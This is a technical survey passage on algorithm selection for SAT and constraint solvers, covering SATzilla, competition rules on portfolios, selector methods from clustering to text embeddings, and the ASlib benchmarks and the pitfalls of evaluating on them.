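SATzilla's 2003 entry came second in two categories and third in another. In 2007, against more than 30 solvers, SATzilla won three gold medals, one silver and one bronze. It won gold for random formulas (satisfiable and unsatisfiable combined), handmade formulas (also combined), and unsatisfiable handmade formulas. Local search solvers took all the medals for satisfiable random formulas, and SATzilla's portfolio included them only as pre-solvers. The team did not enter a version for industrial formulas, because it was short of time and could submit only three solvers.

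After the competition, Xu and colleagues built several more versions to measure what each round of changes added. The table gives the percentage of test formulas solved within 1,200 seconds, counting only formulas that at least one of 19 solvers could solve. The last column covers all three categories together.

| Version | Random | Handmade | Industrial | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single solver | 78.4 | 72.4 | 85.9 | 62.9 |
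| SATzilla as in 2007 | 85.4 | 80.4 | 87.6 | 83.1 |
| Newer solvers and more training formulas | 86.5 | 87.4 | 89.0 | 87.0 |
| Local search solvers and redesign added | 97.8 | 95.6 | 93.1 | 91.1 |
| One selector for all categories | 95.8 | 88.0 | 92.7 | 92.9 |

An oracle would solve all of these formulas. Measured by the number solved, the redesigned version therefore closed 90% of the gap on random formulas, 84% on handmade ones and 51% on industrial ones. Selection improved results most on the mixture, where the best single solver failed on more than a third of the formulas.

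The redesigned selector now predicted competition scores, and the researchers automated the choice of pre-solvers, comparing 288 combinations. Predicting scores also made it easier to include local search solvers, since a solver that fails scores zero. The researchers made these changes together, so the table cannot show which mattered most. Preliminary experiments suggest that local search helped greatly on random formulas and slightly on industrial ones, but made results on handmade ones worse.

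The version for all categories uses six models per solver, one for each combination of category and satisfiability. It did best on the mixture but lost almost eight points on handmade formulas, partly because its classifier often wrongly predicted whether they were satisfiable.

The test formulas came from the same collection as the training formulas, so these results show how SATzilla performs on familiar kinds of problem. The competitions were a harder test because they used formulas the team had not seen. In 2009, SATzilla again won three golds and two other medals.

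SATzilla's approach worked less well on industrial formulas, a category the competition later renamed "application". In their 2012 paper, Xu and colleagues retrained the 2009 design on data from the 2011 competition. It solved 70.3% of the application formulas, while the best solver in its portfolio solved 71.7% alone and the oracle 84.3%. It closed −11% of the gap between that solver and the oracle, compared with 92% on random formulas. The application solvers tended to be slow on the same formulas, which left less to gain from choosing between them, and the features now took an average of 158 seconds to compute. A new version that replaced the running-time models with pairwise decision forests closed 29% of the gap.

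### Why the SAT Competition excluded portfolios

By 2011 other teams were entering portfolios too. That year two of these portfolios, 3S and ppfolio, won seven gold and 16 other medals in 18 categories. 3S combined selection with a schedule, but ppfolio only ran other people's solvers side by side. The website of CRIL, a French computer science laboratory, describes ppfolio as "not clever at all" and suggests using it as a minimum standard for more sophisticated systems. The SATzilla team did not want to discourage work on new solvers, so it stayed out of the main contest and entered a separate track for analysing the results.

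The SAT Challenge replaced the SAT Competition in 2012 and had a separate track for portfolios. Portfolio developers pressed to enter the main tracks as well, and the organisers agreed. SATzilla won the application track, solving 531 of 600 formulas. Glucose, the best entry built on a single solving method, solved 475, and picking the best solver for each formula would have solved 568. SATzilla also won the track for hard combinatorial problems, where the best single-method solver came seventh.

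Balint and colleagues, who organised the SAT Challenge, argued on behalf of solver developers that a portfolio uses their solvers as finished components and then competes with them for the same medals. They also doubted that such a contest measured progress. Developers rarely release their solvers before a competition, so portfolios have to use older ones. If a portfolio of two-year-old solvers wins, that does not mean solvers have failed to improve since then. Bischl and colleagues, who work on algorithm selection, acknowledge that big wins by portfolios can cause resentment and keep new solvers from getting the attention they deserve.

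The 2013 SAT Competition restricted all but one of its tracks to "core solvers", which could use at most two solving engines. Portfolios with more engines could enter only the remaining track, which was open to any kind of solver. The 2014 rules kept the limit of two.

Selection researchers largely accepted the separation. In 2012, before the rule came in, Xu and colleagues had recommended judging portfolios separately and giving them access to every solver submitted that year. They objected to how the competition valued solvers, and proposed medals for those that contribute most to a portfolio. A solver called Sol had ranked 11th of 24 in its category in 2011, but without it SATzilla would have solved 8.1% fewer of the handmade formulas. Without Glucose2, the winner for applications, SATzilla would have solved only 0.4% fewer formulas in that category, because similar solvers could take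 its place. Fréchette, Kotthoff and colleagues also object that judging solvers by their performance alone rewards near-copies of good ones.

Bischl and colleagues add that the competitions were a poor test of selectors. Organisers choose formulas that are hard for current solvers, while a selector in practical use has to handle easy ones too. The formulas also change every year, which makes progress difficult to track. Bischl and colleagues therefore evaluated selectors separately, on shared data. Balint and colleagues similarly suggested a track in which the organisers would train every selection method on the same solvers and formulas. Researchers still disagreed about what counts as the state of the art. Someone with a formula to solve should care about the best portfolio, but a researcher testing a new solving technique needs a comparison of individual solvers.

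The organisers have kept the restriction, with some exceptions. Froleyks, Heule and colleagues (2021), in *SAT Competition 2020*, explain that it is meant to encourage people to write new solvers, and that selection, though interesting, is not the competition's current focus. In 2020, portfolios of solvers by different groups could enter only a "No-Limits" track. The current rules, in the SAT Competition's *Mandatory participation requirements for SAT solvers*, still bar "pure portfolios" of solvers by different groups of authors. An entry may combine solvers that use different methods, such as backtracking and local search, but not solvers that apply different strategies within the same method. Authors who wrote every part of their entry are exempt, as are all entries in the Cloud Track.

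## From 2009: other ways to learn the choice

SATzilla's early versions predicted how long every solver would take. But to choose between two solvers, a selector only needs to know which is better and roughly by how much. From about 2009, researchers built selectors that focus on this choice, often without predicting running times.

### Grouping similar instances

One way is to group the training instances and learn a single choice for each group. *ISAC* (Kadioglu, Malitsky and colleagues, 2010) does this to tune a solver's parameters. It clusters the training instances by their features and tunes the solver separately for each cluster. A new instance gets the settings of the cluster whose centre is nearest. When ISAC is used to select solvers, it stores the best solver for each cluster instead of the best settings.

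ISAC takes little compute to run, but it forms its clusters from features alone and uses running times only afterwards. Two instances that need different solvers can therefore end up in the same cluster if they differ in only one feature out of a hundred.

*AutoFolio* (Lindauer, Hoos and colleagues, 2015) describes cost-sensitive hierarchical clustering, a 2013 system that uses running times to form the groups. It starts with all the training instances in one group and splits them in two by the value of one feature. It chooses the split that gives the best performance when each part uses its own best solver, then splits each part in the same way. In the four-instance table of the opening section, B is the best single solver, with a PAR10 of 295. If some feature separates the first and third instances from the second and fourth, the system can use A for one pair and C for the other, which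 lowers PAR10 to 16.25.

### Nearest neighbours and schedules

Clusters have fixed borders, so an instance near the edge may get a solver that suits instances on the far side of its cluster. A nearest-neighbour selector avoids fixed borders by finding the $k$ training instances whose features are closest to those of the new instance and running the solver that did best on them.

3S, the medal-winning portfolio of 2011, runs a fixed schedule of solvers for the first 10% of the time limit, then one solver chosen by nearest neighbours for the rest. It gives closer neighbours more weight and varies the size of the neighbourhood with the region of the feature space.

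Amadini, Gabbrielli and Mauro (2013), in *SUNNY*, build a new schedule for every instance, in four steps:

1. Find the $k$ nearest training instances.
2. Find the smallest set of solvers that together solve as many of these neighbours as possible. If several sets qualify, take the one with the lowest average time.
3. Divide the time limit into equal slots. Each chosen solver gets one slot for every neighbour it solves, and a backup solver gets one for every neighbour that none of them solves.
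4. Run the solvers in order of their average time on the neighbours, fastest first.

The example has five neighbours, four solvers and a limit of 1,800 seconds. Solvers 1 and 4 solve two neighbours each, solver 2 solves one, and no solver solves the remaining neighbour. Each solver gets one slot per neighbour it solves, and the backup, solver 3, gets one for the unsolved neighbour, which makes six slots of 300 seconds. Solvers 4 and 1 run first, for 600 seconds each, followed by solver 3 and then solver 2, for 300 seconds each.

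The example also shows that a schedule can fail on an instance from its own neighbourhood, as *sunny-as2* (2020) notes. Solver 2 is in the schedule because it solved one neighbour in 593 seconds, but it gets only 300. An older system, CPHydra, computes how much time each solver needs and would cover all four solvable neighbours. But this calculation is NP-hard, and Amadini and colleagues report that with more than eight solvers it sometimes took over half an hour.

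Amadini and colleagues tested SUNNY in simulations on 4,642 constraint problems, which ask for values of variables that satisfy a list of conditions. With eleven solvers and a limit of 1,800 seconds, SUNNY solved 77.8% of them, compared with 51.6% for the single best solver, which closes 93% of the gap in problems solved. The versions of 3S, SATzilla and CPHydra that they ran solved 76.9%, 75.9% and 73.2% of the same problems. They had adapted 3S and SATzilla from SAT themselves and did not tune them, so SUNNY's 0.9-point lead over 3S is weak evidence that it is better.

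The schedules were short, as the second step chose 1.2 to 1.4 solvers on average. But running only the solver that solved the most neighbours gave clearly worse results, so even a little hedging was worthwhile.

Nearest-neighbour selectors have no model to fit, so adding a newly solved instance only means adding a row to a table. Some routers for language models work the same way. But the choice depends on the distance between instances' features, so an irrelevant feature counts as much as a decisive one unless someone removes it or reduces its weight.

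### Weighting mistakes by their cost

*SATzilla2012* (Xu, Hutter and colleagues, 2012) replaced SATzilla's running-time models with pairwise voting. For every pair of solvers (465 pairs for 31 solvers), a forest of 99 decision trees predicts which will do better on the instance, and that solver gets a vote. The solver with the most votes runs.

Some mistakes matter far more than others. In the four-instance table, choosing A instead of C on the fourth instance adds 970 seconds of PAR10, while choosing B instead of A on the third adds 20. SATzilla2012 therefore weights each training instance by the difference in performance between the two solvers in the pair. Xu, Hutter and colleagues had introduced such weights in 2011 to choose among configurations of a solver for mixed integer programming, which is optimisation in which some variables must be whole numbers.

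The next table gives the better solver of each pair and the weight in seconds of PAR10.

| Instance | A or B | A or C | B or C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, 80 | A, 990 | B, 910 |
| 2 | B, 950 | C, 995 | C, 45 |
| 3 | A, 20 | A, 980 | B, 960 |
| 4 | tie, 0 | C, 970 | C, 970 |
| Sum | B by 850 | A by 5 | B by 855 |

Suppose the features are the same for all four instances, so each forest must give the same answer for all of them. Without weights, A beats B because it wins on two instances and loses on one, and the other two contests are tied at two instances each. The selector therefore runs A, although its PAR10 is 507.5. With weights, B wins both of its contests, so the selector runs B, the single best solver, whose PAR10 is 295.

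For each pair of solvers, the difference between the summed weights equals the difference between their total PAR10 scores. When the features carry no information, weighted voting therefore selects the solver with the best average PAR10 on the training instances, while unweighted voting can do much worse.

The votes themselves are not weighted by margin, so a solver that is slightly better than most others can collect more votes than one that is far safer. Training can also be slow. SATzilla tries every pre-solving schedule of up to three solvers and fits new forests for each, which took up to four days of processor time in tests by Lindauer and colleagues.

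### Stacked models

In a stacked selector, one layer of models supplies the input for another. SATzilla already had an element of this in 2007, when it mixed two running-time predictions using an estimate of whether the formula was satisfiable.

SNNAP, from 2013, predicts the running time of every solver, then looks for nearest neighbours using these predictions instead of the original features. Two instances are close if the same solvers are predicted to do well on both. Features unrelated to running time therefore lose most of their influence, which addresses the main weakness of SUNNY and 3S.

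But errors in the first layer now distort the distances in the second. The first layer's predictions are also usually more accurate for the instances it was trained on, so a second layer trained on those predictions will rely on them too heavily. The usual remedy is to train the second layer on predictions for instances held out of the first layer's training.

### Timeouts as incomplete observations

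In statistics, a run that stops at the time limit is a censored observation. Medical researchers have the same kind of data when a study ends while some patients are still alive. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics developed for such data, can use it without guessing the missing times.

Tornede, Wever and colleagues (2020), in *Run2Survive*, apply it to solvers. For each solver $a$, they estimate the survival function

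$$S_a(t, x) = P(T_a \ge t \mid x),$$

the probability that the solver is still running after $t$ seconds on an instance with features $x$. The estimate comes from a random survival forest, whose trees sort the training instances into groups with different running times. Suppose a new instance lands in a group of ten, of which the solver finished one after 5 seconds and another after 20, and timed out on the rest. The tree adds up the share of unfinished runs that end at each point, $1/10 + 1/9 \approx 0.21$, and puts the chance of a timeout at $e^{-0.21}$, or about 81%. The eight timeouts need no invented running times, because they affect the result only by being among the runs still unfinished at 5 and 20 seconds.

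Each solver now has a distribution of running times, and the selector picks the one with the lowest expected loss, $\mathbb{E}[L(T_a)]$, where $L$ expresses how bad a long run is. Suppose the limit is 100 seconds and one solver always takes 60, while another takes 10 seconds with a probability of 80% and otherwise times out. The risky solver wins if the loss is the time used, with an average of 28 seconds, but the steady one wins under PAR10, where the risky one scores 208.

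Tornede and colleagues also tried losses of the form $t^\alpha$, where a larger $\alpha$ makes the choice more cautious. In this example, $\alpha = 2$ still leads to the risky solver, while $\alpha = 4$ leads to the steady one. They tuned $\alpha$ on the training data because the estimated probabilities are uncertain, and minimising expected PAR10 may give too much weight to a small error in the estimated chance of a timeout.

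They tested the method on 26 data sets from ASlib. In some of these, more than 70% of the runs were censored. The version with a tuned loss beat the single best solver on all but one data set, and none of the older methods did so on as many. It beat all of the older methods on 12 data sets. Compared with minimising the expected running time, the more cautious tuned loss gave better results on 11 data sets and worse results on 7. The older methods ran without pre-solvers, and SUNNY ran without its schedules, so the test compares learning methods rather than complete systems.

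In its early years, SATzilla made more accurate predictions when each timeout was replaced with a running time estimated by Schmee and Hahn's method. But Tornede and colleagues found that, with random forests, this method gave no better selections on the median data set than recording each timeout as a run that ended at the limit. More accurate predictions do not improve selection if they leave the order of the solvers unchanged.

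### AutoFolio: searching for a selector

By 2015 there were many selectors, and none was best on every data set. Lindauer and colleagues therefore treated the design of a selector as a tuning problem. Their system, AutoFolio, builds on a program that can imitate six kinds of selector, including regression, clustering, nearest neighbours, pairwise voting and SNNAP. Its 54 parameters also control choices such as how long to spend computing features, how to fill in missing ones and whether to run pre-solvers.

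A tuning program called SMAC searches these settings. It tries a setting, measures the PAR10 by cross-validation within the training instances, and updates a model of how the settings affect the score. It uses this model to decide what to try next. The search took 24 days of processor time per data set, or about a weekend on a desktop computer with several cores. Collecting the running times had taken an average of 212 days of processor time.

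The table gives the share of the gap closed on five of the thirteen data sets, calculated from the PAR10 scores that Lindauer and colleagues report. The SATzilla entry is a 2015 version that uses pairwise voting. The container problem is to sort stacks of containers in a port before a ship arrives. Solving quantified formulas is a problem related to SAT but harder.

| Data set | ISAC | SNNAP | SATzilla | AutoFolio |
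|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containers | 17% | −30% | 56% | 74% |
| Quantified formulas | 59% | 20% | 87% | 91% |
| Industrial SAT, 2011 | 6% | 27% | 11% | 36% |
| Random SAT, 2012 | 26% | −5% | 16% | 25% |
| Mixed SAT, 2012 | −1% | 54% | 73% | 69% |
| Median of all 13 | 22% | 46% | 73% | 74% |

AutoFolio and SATzilla have almost the same median score, and each does better than the other on several data sets. AutoFolio's advantage is that it rarely does badly. Its lowest score on any of the thirteen data sets is 25%, compared with 11% for SATzilla. ISAC and SNNAP sometimes do worse than the single best solver. They had no pre-solvers, which may partly explain their lower scores.

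To find the source of the gain, Lindauer and colleagues changed the default settings into the tuned ones step by step on six of their ten training-test splits of the mixed SAT data. In five of the six, the search had switched off a group of features that took too long to compute, and this change alone accounted for 99% of the improvement on average.

Giving AutoFolio a larger search space didn't help either. A version restricted to pairwise voting did best overall. One that could also switch every feature and solver on or off did worst, because there was too little time to explore so many combinations. On a set of logic programs, the search improved PAR10 by about 30% on the training instances, but the improvement disappeared on the test instances.

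A selector designed for one task can still beat an automatic search. *Learning to Select SAT Encodings for Pseudo-Boolean and Linear Integer Constraints* (2023) studies how to choose among translations of a constraint problem into SAT. Its purpose-built selector gave shorter running times than AutoFolio with an hour of tuning. AutoFolio did better with features made for these constraints than with generic ones, so part of the advantage of expertise comes from the features.

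### From hand-made features to graphs

Designing features takes a lot of work, and each kind of problem needs its own. Kerschke and colleagues describe a collection of 311 features for planning tasks, some of which require translating the task into a SAT formula first. Researchers have therefore tried to have programs learn features directly from the instances. By late 2026 this had become much easier, but learned features had not clearly outperformed good hand-made ones.

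A graph neural network can learn such a description from a formula. The formula is represented as a graph with one node for each clause and two for each variable, one for its plain form and one for its negated form. Links connect each clause to the variables it contains. The network gives every node a few numbers and repeatedly updates them using those of neighbouring nodes. It then combines the numbers of all the nodes into one description and uses it to predict the best solver. Training adjusts the updates and the prediction together.

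GraSS, a SAT selector from 2024, works in this way. Szeider (2026), in *Algorithm Selection with Zero Domain Knowledge via Text Embeddings*, calls its results competitive but notes that experts designed its nodes' starting values. *GraphBench* (2025), a graph-learning benchmark, also gives its nodes starting values modelled on SATzilla's features, and states that the best methods for selecting SAT solvers still rely on hand-made features.

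For planning, the best-known example is Delfi, which won the track for optimal plans at the 2018 International Planning Competition. It turned each planning task into a graph, converted the graph into a small greyscale image, and used a type of neural network developed for image recognition to choose a planner.

A selector can also use a graph without a neural network. Pellegrino and Mauro (2026), in *Using Weisfeiler-Leman Features for Algorithm Selection in Constraint Optimisation*, start by giving every node a colour for its type, such as variable, addition or equality. Each node then gets a new colour that depends on its old one and on those of the nodes that point to it. After one or two rounds, the features are the shares of nodes with each colour. The colouring needs no training, and it distinguishes any two graphs that a standard graph network can.

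The basic method gives unrelated colours to the condition that three variables must all differ and to the same condition on two variables. Pellegrino and Mauro avoid this by ignoring the number of inputs when they colour such nodes and counting the inputs separately.

They tested the features on 289 problems from the MiniZinc Challenges of 2023 to 2025, with three solvers to choose from. Under the contest's scoring rule, the best version did only slightly better than hand-made features, closing 48% of the gap on average compared with 45%. These figures pair each set of features with the learning method that suited it best. When both used random forests, the hand-made features were slightly ahead of most versions of the new ones. The scores leave out the time needed to compute the features, which was usually under a second for both kinds but shorter for the hand-made ones.

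*Automatic Feature Learning for Essence* (2024) reports a similar result for features that a neural network learned from descriptions of car-sequencing problems, in which a factory decides the order of cars on an assembly line. With AutoFolio as the selector, hand-made features did slightly better on average than the learned ones.

### Reading the instance as text

Most instances are text files, so a selector can also treat them as text. Earlier attempts trained a network to do this, with mixed results. Szeider reports that a 2024 system by Salinas-Pinto and colleagues, which took the raw text of SAT formulas as input, still did worse than the single best solver on industrial formulas.

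Szeider's own system, ZeroFolio, trains no network. It shuffles the lines of the file, keeps the first 10,000 characters and sends them to a language model's embedding service, which turns the text into a list of 3,072 numbers. Similar texts get similar lists. The selector then finds the ten training instances with the nearest lists, averages each solver's PAR10 on them, giving closer neighbours more weight, and runs the solver with the lowest average. Shuffling helps because the service processes only part of a long file, and a random sample of lines is more representative than the beginning.

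ZeroFolio used the same settings on eleven ASlib data sets from seven kinds of problem. It closed between 18% and 89% of the gap, with a median of 63%. A random forest with hand-made features closed between −22% and 75%, with a median of 40%, and beat ZeroFolio on only two data sets.

These figures overstate the advantage of text embeddings, because much of it came from the selector. The random forest was trained only to predict the fastest solver, ignoring how much slower each wrong choice would be, while ZeroFolio uses the full PAR10 scores of neighbouring instances. When Szeider gave the hand-made features to the same nearest-neighbour selector, they beat ZeroFolio on eight of the eleven data sets. On the three data sets with published results for AutoFolio, ZeroFolio's PAR10 was 6 to 9% higher, even though AutoFolio's scores included the time for computing features.

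The embeddings do capture useful information. On the mixed SAT data, the random forest closed 75% of the gap and ZeroFolio closed 68%, but averaging the two selectors' preferences closed 79%. An embedding of the unshuffled text closed 66%, while simple counts of short character sequences in the same text closed only 55%.

ZeroFolio's main attraction is convenience. An embedding costs about 0.2 cents, and nobody has to write a program to compute features. Such programs are slow and sometimes fail. Szeider cites a 2024 finding that SATzilla's original feature program failed on more than a fifth of modern competition formulas. But users still have to run every solver on the training instances, and the best embeddings come from commercial services that may change or disappear. With an open model that users can run themselves, ZeroFolio beat the random forest on six of the eleven data sets, compared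 with ten for the best commercial model in the same test.

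## 2015 to 2017: shared benchmarks and two competitions

Until about 2015, most teams tested their selectors on solvers and instances they had chosen themselves. Comparing two selectors meant getting someone else's program to work or rerunning dozens of solvers on thousands of instances. Bischl and colleagues built the ASlib library to remove this obstacle.

### What ASlib stores

For each of its data sets, ASlib contains:

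- the result of every solver on every instance, which is usually a running time but can also be the quality of an answer
- the features of every instance, and a record of any failures in computing them
- for most data sets, the time needed to compute each group of features
- a fixed division of the instances into ten parts for cross-validation.

With these tables, a researcher can test a selector without running any solvers, by looking up the running time of the solver it picks and adding the time for computing the features. All selectors are tested on the same solvers, instances and hardware, and anyone can reproduce a result exactly. The feature records matter because computing features can be slow and can fail. On random SAT formulas from 2012, one group of features took almost 9 seconds on average and failed on 37% of the formulas.

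The second release had 17 data sets from six kinds of problem. Bischl and colleagues tried seven standard learning methods on them as a baseline. Random forests that predict running times did best on 13 of the 17 and closed 65% of the gap on average. Clustering closed 22% on average and did worse than the single best solver on three data sets. They found that between three and nine features gave better scores than the full set of up to 193. But they picked those features using the same instances they scored them on, so the small feature sets look better than they are.

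Most of the data sets in ASlib come from publications that reported success with algorithm selection, so an average over them probably overstates what selection would gain on a problem where it hasn't been tried. Bischl and colleagues also warn that researchers will gradually fit their selectors to public test data unless new data sets keep arriving.

### Two competitions with different rules

Researchers held two competitions based on ASlib, the ICON Challenge on Algorithm Selection in 2015 and the Open Algorithm Selection Challenge in 2017. Each attracted eight entries from four groups. Lindauer and colleagues describe the rules, which differed in several ways:

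| | 2015 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | A complete program, run by the organisers | Only the program's choices |
| Data sets | 13, all public | 11, of which 8 were new and secret |
| Training time | 12 processor hours per data set | Unlimited |
| Training-test splits | 10 | 1 |
| Before selection | At most one pre-solver | Any schedule, with features computed at any point |
| Score | Average of three measures | PAR10, or quality of the answers |

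The 2015 competition scored entries on PAR10, the number of instances solved, and the time lost compared with picking the fastest solver for each instance. Running the entries took the organisers 4,685 hours of processor time. In 2017 they gave entrants the features of the test instances and asked only for a solver or schedule for each one, which was much less work.

For more variety, the organizers also allowed at most two data sets from any field in 2017, because seven of the 13 in 2015 were about SAT. Three of the 2017 data sets measured the quality of answers instead of running time. On these, entrants had to name a single solver and the time spent computing features did not count, because ASlib did not record how good each solver's answer was partway through a run.

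The table gives the average gap closed by each entry.

| Rank | 2015 | Gap closed | 2017 | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | zilla | 63% | ASAP.v2 | 62% |
| 2 | zillafolio | 63% | ASAP.v3 | 60% |
| 3 | AutoFolio | 61% | Sunny-fkvar | 57% |
| 4 | ASAP_RF | 58% | Sunny-autok | 43% |
| 5 | ASAP_kNN | 58% | Star-Zilla | 7% |
| 6 | flexfolio-schedules | 56% | Star-Zilla, dynamic | 4% |
| 7 | sunny | 52% | AS-RF | −110% |
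| 8 | sunny-presolv | 52% | AS-ASL | −151% |

The 2015 winner, zilla, was a new version of SATzilla. Measured by PAR10 alone, it closed 66% of the gap, slightly more than the 2017 winner, but the 2017 data sets were more varied and most were new to the entrants. On the one data set that both competitions used, the best results were nearly the same. Lindauer and colleagues conclude that the field had made little progress between the two competitions.

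The differences among the 2015 entries were too small to be statistically significant. The organisers ran a simple selector outside the competition, with untuned regression models and no pre-solver, and it would have come fourth. Extra tuning also gained little. Allowing AutoFolio 48 hours of training instead of 12 raised its score by less than two points.

In 2017, both AS-RF and AS-ASL did worse on average than always running the single best solver. Their averages exaggerate how badly they did, because gap closed has no lower limit. AS-RF scored −748% on one data set and −280% on another. Without those two data sets, AS-RF would have averaged about −20% and AS-ASL about −38%, still worse than the single best solver. AS-RF did well on one data set, closing 84% of the gap. The task there is to find the network of dependencies that best fits some data, a problem AS-RF's developers had studied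 in their own research.

Star-Zilla's low scores came from a bug. Its developers submitted a corrected version after the deadline but before the organisers released the test data, and it closed 43% of the gap. The bug had lowered Star-Zilla's score by more than the difference between first and fourth place.

### Choosing among selectors

No entry in the 2017 competition was best on every data set, and five of the eight came first or tied for first on at least one. Using the best entry for each data set would have closed 71% of the gap, compared with 62% for the overall winner.

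Two of the data sets had the same constraint problems, solvers and features, but one measured running time and the other the quality of the answers. Sunny-fkvar closed 95% of the gap on running time but only 11% on quality. ASAP.v2 closed 59% on running time and 98% on quality. In 2015, zilla's average rank was 1.4 on the SAT data sets and 6.5 on the others, so it might not have won with fewer SAT data sets.

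Selectors therefore complement each other as solvers do, and choosing one is another algorithm selection problem. The simplest solution is to test several selectors on the training instances and keep the best. The 2015 runner-up, zillafolio, did this with zilla and AutoFolio, but scored almost the same as zilla alone.

One can also choose a selector separately for each instance. Tornede, Wever and Hüllermeier (2020), in *Towards Meta-Algorithm Selection*, found that this sometimes helps, but that methods good at choosing solvers generally have trouble choosing selectors. Tornede, Gehring and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm Selection on a Meta Level*, tested the idea with seven selectors on 13 ASlib data sets and found that learning which selector to use for each instance did not improve the results.

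Choosing among selectors offers less to gain than choosing among solvers. If every selector picks solver A for an instance that only solver C can solve, choosing a different selector won't help. The baseline is also harder to beat, because it is the best selector instead of the best solver.

Combining several selectors worked better. Tornede and colleagues built ensembles in which each selector votes for a solver or ranks the solvers, and the solver with the most support runs. Suppose three selectors choose between two solvers, and each is right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right 78% of the time. In practice the benefit is smaller, because selectors trained on the same data and features tend to make the same mistakes. Running several selectors adds little time, since most of the computation is in training them.

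### Where selection gained little

Results differ widely between data sets, which averages over all of them do not show. The table shows how much of the gap the median and best entries closed on the hardest data sets, with two easy ones for comparison.

| Data set | Year | Median entry | Best entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial SAT, 2011 | 2015 | 0% | 13% |
| Random SAT, 2012 | 2015 | 0% | 23% |
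| Industrial SAT, 2012 | 2015 | 10% | 41% |
| Industrial SAT, 2003–2016 | 2017 | 23% | 35% |
| Machine-learning methods | 2017 | 0% | 21% |
| Random SAT, 2011 | 2015 | 92% | 96% |
| Constraint problems, some solved via SAT | 2015 | 84% | 95% |

On the machine-learning data set, the task was to choose one of 30 learning methods for each of 105 collections of data. Six of the eight entries closed 5% of the gap or less. The oracle was only about 2% better than the single best method, so a wrong choice reduced performance only slightly, but the right one was also hard to recognise. To check whether anything could be learned from this data set, Lindauer and colleagues tested a simple random forest on 100 random splits. On half of the splits it closed no more than 10% of the gap, and on 18% it did worse than the single best method. On the split used in the competition it closed 32%, more than any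 entry.

Industrial SAT formulas were especially hard for selectors that build a schedule of solvers for each instance. Many of these formulas need a large part of the 5,000-second limit even with a suitable solver, so dividing the time often leaves no solver with enough. The two Sunny entries, which use such schedules, had the worst PAR10 scores of the eight entries on the 2011 industrial formulas. Schedules suit problems on which a solver tends to succeed quickly or not at all, and the Sunny entries came first and third on the problem of sorting containers in a port.

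Computing features can also use up the time available for solving. *The Fractal Dimension of SAT Formulas* (2013) reports a test in which a team at IBM ran its own portfolio with two sets of features. With SATzilla's 138 features, the portfolio solved 82.7% of the instances ignoring the time to compute the features, but only 42.85% when that time was counted. With five features that were quicker to compute, it solved 87.2% and 75.8%, respectively.

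### A lucky random seed

ASAP.v2 won in 2017 partly by luck. Like many selectors, it makes some random choices, which depend on a starting number called the seed. Lindauer and colleagues reran it with 1,500 seeds on the constraint problems scored by quality, where it had closed 98% of the gap. The chance of doing that well was 0.466%, or about 7 runs in 1,500.

With its median score on this data set, ASAP.v2 would have ranked third overall. It beat Sunny-fkvar by an average of only 5 points over eleven data sets, so losing 55 points on one of them would have erased its lead. ASAP.v3 had the same score on that data set and may have been just as lucky.

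The 2015 competition averaged results over ten splits, so luck in the choice of split affected it less than the 2017 competition. The 2017 results still separate the best entries from the worst, but the differences among the top six were not statistically significant.

### Why the oracle can look too good

Chance also affects the oracle. Suppose a portfolio contains five copies of the same solver under different names, and each copy is equally likely to take 1 second or 100 seconds on an instance. Each copy takes 50.5 seconds on average, so a selector gains nothing by choosing among them.

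Now suppose a researcher runs each copy once and records the fastest time as the oracle's. All five are slow only once in 32 times, so the recorded oracle averages about 4 seconds:

$$\frac{31}{32} \times 1 + \frac{1}{32} \times 100 \approx 4.1.$$

The table of results now has a gap of more than 46 seconds, and no selector can close any of it. Running all five copies at once on separate processors until one finishes would take 4 seconds on average, but a selector has to choose one copy before anyone knows which will happen to be fastest.

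Cameron, Hoos and Leyton-Brown (2016) identified this problem and measured it in *Bias in Algorithm Portfolio Performance Evaluation*. They ran 21 randomised SAT solvers 50 times each on 50 random formulas. The usual oracle, which takes the fastest of one run per solver on each formula, had a PAR10 of 5,961 seconds. A corrected oracle, which picks the solver with the best average on each formula, had a PAR10 of 8,367 seconds, and the single best solver had 21,350. About 16% of the apparent gap between the single best solver and the usual oracle was therefore not real, and a perfect selector would have closed only 84% of it.

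The error grows with the number of randomised solvers and shrinks when researchers average over more runs. But extra runs take a lot of processor time. Cameron and colleagues needed almost eight years of it for this experiment and a similar one on 44 handmade formulas.

This probably explains part of the poor results on the 2012 random formulas, where most of the best solvers were randomised and ASlib had only one run of each. Lindauer and colleagues advised against using that data set and planned to remove it. The same effect cannot explain much of the difficulty with industrial formulas, because in the SAT Competition data that Cameron and colleagues studied, randomised solvers made up 81% of the oracle's choices on random formulas but only 4% on industrial ones.

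### What has changed since

ASlib results published in 2026 do not show a clear improvement over those from 2017. Szeider tested ZeroFolio, the selector that reads instances as text, on seven of the 2017 data sets. The next table compares it with the competition entries.

| Data set | ASAP.v2, 2017 | Best entry, 2017 | ZeroFolio, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed SAT | 68% | 69% | 68% |
| Industrial SAT | 35% | 35% | 27% |
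| MaxSAT, unweighted | 51% | 59% | 55% |
| MaxSAT, weighted | 83% | 91% | 41% |
| Quantified formulas | 70% | 85% | 63% |
| Mixed integer programming | 51% | 51% | 18% |
| Constraint problems, by time | 59% | 95% | 74% |

MaxSAT is a version of SAT in which the goal is to satisfy as many clauses as possible. ZeroFolio beat the 2017 winner on two data sets, tied with it on one and did worse on four.

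The comparison is only approximate. ASlib does not include the instances themselves, so Szeider could test only those he found elsewhere, and he used different splits. ZeroFolio also picks a single solver, while the 2017 entries could run a schedule of solvers first. Industrial SAT remains hard for ZeroFolio too.

Szeider also found duplicate instances in the mixed SAT data. If one copy is in the training set and the other in the test set, a nearest-neighbour selector can look up the answer. Dropping the extra weight for closer neighbours raised ZeroFolio's PAR10 on that data set by 33%, but by only 2% once Szeider removed the duplicates. The duplicates had greatly exaggerated the benefit of this weighting, though ZeroFolio still beat the random forest on as many data sets as before.

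Better features may help with newer formulas. In *Revisiting SATZilla Features in 2024*, Shavit and Hoos (2024) rebuilt SATzilla's feature program to handle larger formulas and fail less often. On formulas from recent SAT competitions, selectors using the new features closed up to 15 times as much of the gap as those using the old ones. The old features must have closed less than 7% of the gap in that case, so the ratio reflects how outdated they were more than how close the new ones come to the oracle.

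Evaluation has improved as well. *Partition Scores Are Not System Scores* (Zhang, Tang and Zhu, 2026) examines selectors that choose a family of solvers first and then a solver within it. Researchers often score only the choice of family and assume that the best solver in it will run, which amounts to using an oracle for the second choice. A real system has to make that choice itself and will sometimes choose badly.

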